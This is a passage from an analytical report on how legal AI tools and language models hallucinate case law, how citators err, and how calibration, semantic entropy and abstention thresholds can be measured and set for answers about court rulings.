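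Better search would have prevented only some of these hallucinations. The researchers could assign more than one cause to each. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Authority from the wrong place, court or period contributed to 38 percent for Lexis+ AI and 23 percent for Westlaw. Reasoning errors, in which the tool often had a relevant document but misread it, contributed to 28 percent for Lexis+ AI and 61 percent for Westlaw.

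The tools did better on questions with false premises. One question assumed that a six-year time limit applied to a certain kind of lawsuit. Lexis+ AI explained that Congress had since changed the statute and cited the new section.

Answer keys also need dates, because the law can change. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The researchers marked this wrong because in 2023 that court had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, a few weeks after the tests, so a benchmark that kept the old key would penalise a model for stating the current law.

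Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and there appears to be no public retest of the products that lawyers use in late 2026. A fourth person, who graded a sample of 48 answers using only the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85 percent of them.

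### Real cases and false holdings in court

Court records give some evidence about newer products, but no error rate. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered two briefs that a court-appointed lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, an AI tool on Westlaw. The lawyer's office had acquired the tool in August 2025. The judges first became suspicious because one brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

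Farris was appealing a sentence that had been increased because he led others in a drug crime. Every authority that the judges questioned in the briefs was real, but three quotations were invented. The main brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside an increase, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although he had conceded that role.

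Both briefs cited real cases, so a search for nonexistent ones would have found no problem in either. The lawyer admitted that he had not properly checked the drafts. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him, ordered new briefs and referred him for possible discipline. It wrote that citing real authorities did not excuse him, and it cited Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted legal publishers can also produce errors.

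The same court had dealt with a similar problem a few weeks earlier. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), one brief cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the claim that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. But the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech as a whole lacks protection.

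A database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 239 US cases of AI hallucination by lawyers as of February 18, 2026, according to a Fifth Circuit order (2026). That count excludes judges, people representing themselves, and errors that no one noticed. Misstated holdings are probably underrepresented because they take more work to detect than citations to cases that don't exist.

### Recognising an overruled case

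An overruling should be one of the easier relationships to detect, since the later court usually announces it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority in the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later case, about 19,000 words on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two best models.

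| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the overruled case or cases | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Same task, later case from 1810–1881 | 64.7 | 35.3 |
| Same task, later case from 1882–1953 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Same task, later case from 1954–2025 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one | 42.4 | 75.4 |
| Deny that the earlier case overruled the later one | 100 | 100 |

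Some failures were partial. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Supreme Court overruled two decisions, and one model listed only the more recent. A research tool that made this mistake would still present the older one as good law.

Gemini often named an overruled case correctly but did not confirm the overruling when asked about it directly. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. The correct answer to the confirmation question was always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100. A better test would include cases that the later court discussed, criticised or distinguished but left standing. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, too few for a precise score, though GPT-5's decline across the three periods is steep. Both models date from 2025, so these numbers are weak evidence about newer models.

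### Citators and their errors

Lawyers usually rely on a citator, such as Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Westlaw or BCite from Bloomberg Law, to find out how later opinions have treated a case. The citator's editors read those opinions and label how each treats the case, and coloured symbols summarise the labels. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, but it may still be good law on the point a lawyer cares about.

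Citators also make mistakes. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites comparisons by Taylor (2000) and Hellyer (2018), which both found that the main services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. A developer who used citator labels as an answer key would therefore train the model to repeat the editors' errors.

Demir and Canbaz built their test from Hellyer's corrected labels. They dropped relationships that experts might reasonably disagree about and kept the 239 whose later opinion they could find in CourtListener, a free archive of American opinions. Even then, 46 of the 239 had more than one acceptable label, and ten were neutral citations that a commercial service had wrongly marked as negative. Each model read the paragraphs discussing the earlier case and chose a label.

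Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad categories, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with the detailed labels, at 67.7 percent. These scores are less impressive than they seem because a program that always chose "limited or distinguished" from the broad categories would have scored 65 percent, since that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Always choosing "distinguished" from the detailed labels would have scored 55 percent.

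For a lawyer, the most important category is "invalidated", which covers cases that a court has overruled, reversed or otherwise deprived of force. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases and wrongly put about four of the other 209 relationships in this category, a false-alarm rate of about 1.9 percent. But a citator had already flagged every relationship in the test as negative, whereas most citations in ordinary opinions are routine. If a model with the same rates read 10,000 ordinary citations, ten of which invalidated the earlier case, it would find seven of the ten and raise about 190 false alarms. The false-alarm rate on routine citations could be much lower, but someone would have to measure it before using the model as a citator.

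A model's label therefore needs a separate check against the original, like any other claim. If the model and the citator disagree, that is a reason to read the later opinion.

### Citations from memory

Without documents, models can rarely recall which cases a court relied on. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned each of 1,000 recent American opinions into research questions and asked 21 models for the authorities that the court had cited. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.8. When the researchers gave the models some of the citations and asked for the rest, the top score was 6.4.

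For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of low-scoring answers on recall tasks still contained a specific citation or case. Telling the models not to guess made some of them decline more often, but correctness stayed near zero.

The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. A model got no credit for a relevant case that the court did not cite, and most answers were capped at 400 tokens, too short for a long list of authorities. Still, these limits can't easily explain scores below 7.

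Checking a supplied case looked much easier, with scores from 67 to 96. But Mistral 7B, a small older model, scored highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70. This ranking is so odd that the scores probably reflect something other than legal knowledge, such as a tendency to accept or reject whatever case the question names. Chen and colleagues do show convincingly that a model should take citations from a database, not from memory, but their test doesn't measure how well the same models would do with a database.

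### What the text of the law repairs

Supplying the primary text helps most when the answer depends on the provisions of particular documents. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 62.6 percent correctly from memory and 92.5 percent when given the two acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 70.5 to 97.5 percent.

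The gain is much smaller when the model has to find the issues and build an argument. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used 81 practice cases from a University of Passau course that prepares students for Germany's state examination in public law. German legal analysis starts from statutes more than from precedent. For each case, a model had to write a complete legal opinion. Three of the tested models then scored every opinion, including their own, from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the course's solution.

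Thirty-two models took the test without any statutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, far ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in third place with 43.8. The median was 30.2 and the lowest score 4.8. (Claude ran with an additional system prompt, which may explain part of its lead.)

The researchers then gave statutes to seven open models, four of which appear in the table. They tried eight ways of searching for relevant material. They also tried a setting that no real system could use, in which the model received the text of every available provision that the course's solution cited. The available provisions made up 91 percent of those cited.

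| Model | No statutes | Best of eight searches | Provisions from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

The seven models gained only two to six points when they were given the right provisions. Three models that received only the names of the provisions, without their text, improved by at most 0.6 points, so the wording of the law mattered. But no model cited even half of the relevant provisions it was given, and Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mostly to apply the law. They did not give statutes to Claude or Gemini, so the benefit for the strongest models is unknown. No human examiner has graded the opinions.

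In the German test, about 39 percent of the provisions in the solutions were state law, and a collection of only federal statutes could supply at most 54 percent of everything cited. Adding Bavarian law raised this limit to 91 percent, but the scores of five models changed by only −0.8 to +1.8 points because the search still found few of the provisions available to it.

Small models may fail to use a statute at all. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on Bangladesh's bar examination. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it in all three attempts. On the 2022 exam in English, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, got 7 of 100 questions right without statutes and 2 with them. The four-billion-parameter model improved from 32 to 46 with them. In early trials without documents, the models kept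 applying Indian law and cited India's 1973 criminal procedure code instead of Bangladesh's 1898 one. This is presumably because Indian law is much more common in the training text, so a model that hasn't checked the jurisdiction defaults to it.

Training can teach some of this skill. Mahadi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,948 legal questions, each with the relevant provisions in the prompt and often with similar but irrelevant ones too. The smallest model's score with retrieved statutes rose from 2 to 34. The largest model improved in Bangla but got worse on several English tests, so it showed no clear overall gain. The training questions all came with the right law, so the models got no practice noticing when a provision was missing or out of date.

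### False text in an official form

A model that relies on the primary text can be misled by errors in the copy it receives. Molfetta and colleagues also altered the EU documents, changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between two acts so that the text pointed to a wrong answer. Although the prompt allowed the model to disregard anything that seemed misleading, GPT-OSS 120B's score fell to 13.4 percent, well below both its score from memory and the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 14.0 percent. Altering only a fifth of the passages reduced the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model's score from 88 to 36 percent.

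Molfetta and colleagues argue that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more susceptible. Their results support this only in part. GPT-OSS 120B got 54.8 percent right with altered medical texts, but four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law. The two GPT-OSS models had nearly identical scores on the altered legal texts, though one is six times the size of the other. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered legal texts best, scoring 31.8 percent, but it also benefited least from the true ones.

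Following the altered text may not be a mistake in reasoning. If the official journal gives January as a regulation's effective date and the model would otherwise answer March, the model should normally use the journal's date. Training it to rely less on the text it is given could cause the opposite error, ignoring real amendments. It is safer to have software outside the model fetch statutes directly from the official publisher, compare any other copy with that version, and record the date of the text it used.

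Official copies can contain false citations. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* describes an appeal over a district court order that blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. The order contained citations that AI had made up, and an appeals judge asked how the court could be confident that they had not influenced the decision. Such an order has legal force until a higher court sets it aside, so a model should treat it as binding on the parties. But the order's authority is not evidence that the cases it cites exist or support it, so an agent should open each of them.

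### When commentary is the better guide

The order of authority settles conflicts between texts, but it doesn't supply an answer when no binding court has ruled on a question, or when appeals courts in different regions disagree and the Supreme Court hasn't intervened. An agent that insisted on a primary source might then present a single lower-court ruling as the law. A good treatise, a book that covers one field of law in depth, can describe the rulings on both sides and explain which view is gaining ground. American judges also regularly consult the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that the states have adopted with variations, even though the comments are not law.

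Some experiments support using commentary even for settled questions. Zubaer and colleagues cite work by Wardas and Matthes on whether clauses in German employment contracts are valid. Giving a model the full legal sources helped moderately, but short guidelines for examining such clauses helped more. In German public law, lawyers describe problems in terms that seldom appear in the statutes. The terms Zubaer and colleagues checked appeared in 0.4 percent of statute passages and 38.5 percent of court decisions.

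They applied this to about 39,000 headnotes to Bavarian decisions, nearly all of them written by a publisher's editors. Each headnote comes with a list of the provisions involved. Searching for relevant headnotes and then fetching the provisions on their lists retrieved 24 percent of the provisions cited in the solutions, more than any other search method. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this worked as well as supplying the provisions directly. Adding the headnotes' own text to the prompt gave no significant improvement. Headnotes can evidently help a model find the relevant law even where they couldn't adequately replace it.

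Ask Practical Law AI had access only to commentary articles written by a staff of more than 650 lawyers. Magesh and colleagues list four of its errors, and in at least three, the articles were right and the tool misreported them. On the undue burden question, it gave the *Casey* rule but cited three articles that all discussed the overruling of *Casey*, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Ranking those articles below court opinions would not have prevented the mistake.

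Commentary is most useful when a search finds no binding authority, but an agent has to make sure it hasn't missed any. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI what an employee in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, must prove about an employer's motive in a suit over retaliation for taking family leave. The tool answered that the appeals court had not settled the question and described two competing standards. But the appeals court had ruled on it in *Lapham v. Walgreen*, which the tool cited for one of the standards. For the other, it cited older decisions from lower courts. The tool would have found one answer if it had checked the date and court level of each decision.

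## Setting confidence when the common account is wrong

Lexis+ AI was too uncertain about family leave, a question the appeals court had already settled. Propagated errors usually cause overconfidence instead, because a model that has learned one false account from many texts tends to repeat it with confidence. Similarly, GPT-4o was 90 percent confident in a fine it got from a single false article. Most tools for catching doubtful answers look for signs of uncertainty, so they miss such errors.

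### How a good average hides a bad group

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model many questions and sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent. The confidence can be a number that the model states or the probability it gives to the words of its answer. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

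ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model gets 90 percent of 900 ordinary questions right, but only 20 percent of 100 questions on commonly misreported facts. It then answers 830 of the 1,000 questions correctly. If the model states 83 percent confidence every time, all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet the model is 7 points underconfident on the ordinary questions and 63 points overconfident on the misreported facts.

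AUROC and the Brier score reveal part of the problem, but neither shows which questions cause it. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. This model scores 0.5 because its confidence never varies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model's score is 0.141, and it would fall to 0.097 if the model stated 90 percent on the ordinary questions and 20 percent on the others.

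A faulty answer key can make an overconfident model look underconfident. If the 80 wrong answers and the key all gave the common account, a grader would mark those 80 right and the 20 correct answers wrong. Measured accuracy would rise to 89 percent, slightly above the model's confidence.

Statisticians check for hidden failures by measuring calibration within groups. *Multicalibration* requires calibration to hold in many groups at once, but someone has to specify the groups. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a language model's internal representation of each question to learn where the model is over- or underconfident. That could help, but it still needs correctly graded answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) sorts questions by difficulty, which may not isolate misreported facts because a question with a popular wrong answer can look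 easy.

### What the calibration theorems prove

Two theorems connect calibration with error, but both assume a corpus without falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a model calibrated if the probabilities with which it generates facts match how often those facts occur in natural text. They proved that, with high probability,

share of output that is false ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

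The proof uses an old statistical result, that the share of observations seen only once estimates the share of future observations that will be new. If half of the posts about lunch in a corpus report a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of future posts will report lunches that aren't in the corpus. A model that imitates such posts faithfully has to invent about half of its lunches, and nearly all of the invented ones will be false. This holds only if no pattern shows which unseen facts are true and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones.

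The theorem does not imply that a model will err on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the result of a famous case, but this is reassuring only if the repeated statements are true. In the invented *Santa Clara* corpus, 90 of 100 passages contain the error. A model that gives the error a probability of 90 percent matches the corpus exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense even though it states the wrong holding nine times out of ten.

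Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

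error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, so a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will generate errors.

This proof also counts everything in the corpus as valid, so repeating a headnote's false claim from the corpus would not count as an error. Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text only briefly, under "garbage in, garbage out", and do not treat it formally. They expect it to raise error rates and note that later training has reduced some common misconceptions.

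Neither theorem makes errors inevitable in a finished system, because the system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by the way they grade. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

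p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2). This rewards abstention on a misreported fact only if the answer key is right and the model's confidence is low.

### When every sample repeats the error

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for uncertainty in repeated answers. Their method asks a model the same question ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

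semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If the ten answers split five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, and if all ten agree, it is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above correct ones with an AUROC of 0.79. A version that treated every wording as a different answer scored 0.69. The models were mostly from 2023.

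The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. If a model gives the headnote's account 90 percent of the time and the fences 10 percent, its entropy is 0.33, the same as if the percentages were reversed. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the method's AUROC was only 0.58 on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

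In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the errors that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low AUROC follows almost by definition, since errors selected for consistency have almost no entropy. More informatively, varying errors became much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while consistent ones stayed level or increased slightly. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

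Some consistent errors do not come from the corpus. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning, on 22,267 trivia questions. In Qwen3-8B, the number of wrong answers with a probability of at least 95 percent rose from 50 to 1,768. The expected calibration error of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 0.018 to 0.262. The fine-tuned models repeated 68.4 percent of their confident errors in ten further samples, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Many of these errors concerned obscure subjects, so they were probably fabrications. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a weaker check for invented facts than it may seem.

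Asking a different model helps if the models err for different reasons. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference by training a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. Adding this signal raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on science questions.

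Models' errors overlap much more when the models share a misleading assumption. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied documents that give a familiar word a special meaning in one place and rely on it elsewhere. In one contract, for example, "Trademarks" meant only the names in an exhibit, so a duty to report misuse of the Trademarks did not cover a similar name missing from the list. The usual meaning of a word can mislead a model here much as the common account of a case can. On invented documents with redefined common words, GPT-6-astra answered 36.5 percent of questions wrongly without the definition, compared with 4.2 percent for words used in their normal sense. Across all the invented documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash also erred on 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with about 29 percent if the two models' errors had been unrelated.

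Wu and Xiao also tested whether DeepSeek's answers showed signs of being wrong. It got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and in 93 of these cases it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. On redefined words, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Supplying the document's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on all 761 questions from 70 to 97 percent. When DeepSeek wrote its own definition from memory, accuracy reached only 71 percent, because this fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. In real contracts, supplying the document's definition fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer keys, which a model had drafted. Two other models both accepted only 13 of the 20 contract keys they checked.

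### Testing a belief through related questions

A model that has merely memorised an answer may fail on related questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use this to measure how firmly a model holds a correct belief. Their neighbourhood consistency score is

S = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p(target) is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same for m related questions. A model that always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time scores the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71.

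The researchers collected 2,000 facts from science, the arts, social science and sports, with about eight related questions each. A language model used the correct answer to write these questions, which covered details such as a person's profession or country. Other models checked the questions, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

The team then tried to mislead four open models from 2024 and 2025 about facts that they had answered correctly in all 30 samples. In a pilot with one of them, a Qwen3 model, misleading context lowered accuracy on 995 such facts from 100 to 33.8 percent. In the main test, the models saw other agents' answers or comments that favored a wrong answer. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost, in percent, on the facts with the highest and lowest consistency scores.

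| Model | Highest-scoring 35% of facts | Lowest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The score therefore captures information that repeated sampling misses, though misleading text often changed even the firmest beliefs. The advantage also depended on the setting. When the misleading text came from a named source and OLMo 2 reasoned step by step, the two groups lost almost the same amount, 21.9 and 22.6 percent.

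The score probably wouldn't catch a coherent false account. Xu and colleagues stress-tested only correct beliefs, so their experiment can't settle this. But the score measures how well a belief fits with related answers, and a false belief can fit well too. Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts affected models' answers to many indirect questions. If an answer key gave the headnote's version of *Santa Clara*, a question writer might ask whether the case concerned the Fourteenth Amendment and whether later courts cited it on corporate rights. A model that had learned the common account would answer yes to both and get a high score. The checks might not help either, since one of them looked up facts with Google Search, where the common account is easiest to find.

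A better version would draw the related questions from the original document instead of from the expected answer. It might ask which property the state board had wrongly included, and whether the Court needed to consider the constitutional questions. A model that answers "the fences" and "no", but also states that the Court held corporations to be persons, has contradicted itself. This could reveal that a model has learned parts of both accounts, but a model that has learned only the false account may answer consistently.

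Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer with or without distracting context. On 100 newly taught facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the best alternative. They warn that such training could also make false beliefs harder to correct, so developers should check the facts against the original sources before using this training.

### When the right authority is missing

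A model also needs to recognise when none of the available sources supports a claim. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a set of American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out the words describing its holding, which the model must choose from a list. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

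Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows three of each kind. A wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was correct, and a needless abstention means choosing "none" when the correct holding was among the options.

| Model | Type | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions |
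|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |

In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91 percent on its wrong answers. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90 percent still removed many of the wrong ones, but a developer would need passages with known answers to find that threshold.

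The language models were mostly small, cheap ones that ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. A more important limit for propagated errors is that the test takes its "correct" holding from the *citing* court's account, which is secondary. If a passage came from an opinion that cited *Santa Clara* for corporate personhood, the test would count the headnote's claim as correct.

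Demir could nearly halve the errors by accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agrees. On a held-out set of passages, this lowered the share given a wrong holding from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. The share sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation is k times as bad as a needless review, the total harm per 100 passages is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is better once k exceeds about 1.1, which is surely the case for a court filing. But requiring agreement won't catch an error that both models have learned.

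### Choosing when to answer

A developer can set confidence for questions about rulings, studies and other documents as follows.

1. Collect facts whose common account is known to be wrong, for example from audits, corrections and histories of overruled cases, and check each against the original. Add ordinary facts of the same kind, and some that sound like popular errors but are true, so that a model can't score well by denying whatever is popular. If a model gets 20 of 100 misreported facts right, the 95 percent interval is about 13 to 29 percent, which is narrow enough to show a 63-point gap.
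2. Ask each question closed-book, then with secondary accounts, then with the original. Record confidence and accuracy for each group of facts and each kind of support, and don't pool them.
3. Decide how many correct answers one wrong answer would cancel out. If the number is k, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). This is Kalai and colleagues' rule written in terms of cost, and it gives 83 percent for k = 5 and 91 percent for k = 10.
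4. Apply that threshold to the accuracy measured in step 2, not to the model's stated confidence. Repeat the measurement for each field, since *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy thresholds set on one mix of questions don't transfer directly to another.
5. Report with each answer whether it rests on the original, on someone's account of it, or on the model's memory. The software's log should determine this label, because a model can claim to have read an opinion that it never opened.

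The label matters because users rarely know which facts are commonly misreported. Confidence may also become more informative once the model has the relevant text. In Wu and Xiao's contract questions, the AUROC of Jev's confidence rose from 0.64 to 0.87 when Jev received a definition drafted from the contract. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better calibration may not be the only reason for the increase.

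Abstaining can also lower a model's score, and poor confidence estimates make this worse. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k, the model that always states 83 percent does badly at both k = 4 and k = 5. At k = 4, the threshold for answering is 80 percent, so the model answers everything and earns 830 − 4 × 170 = 150 points. It would have earned 450 by abstaining on the 100 misreported facts. At k = 5, the threshold is just over 83 percent, so the model answers nothing and earns zero. It would have earned 360 by answering only the ordinary questions.

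Abstaining takes up a person's time and loses correct answers. Jev withheld more than a quarter of the holdings that were available. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times worse than a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the passages to a person. An agent that can search should therefore try to open the original before it abstains. If it can't open it, it may still give part of the answer, such as that the railroad won *Santa Clara* in 1886, and decline only to state the ground for the decision.
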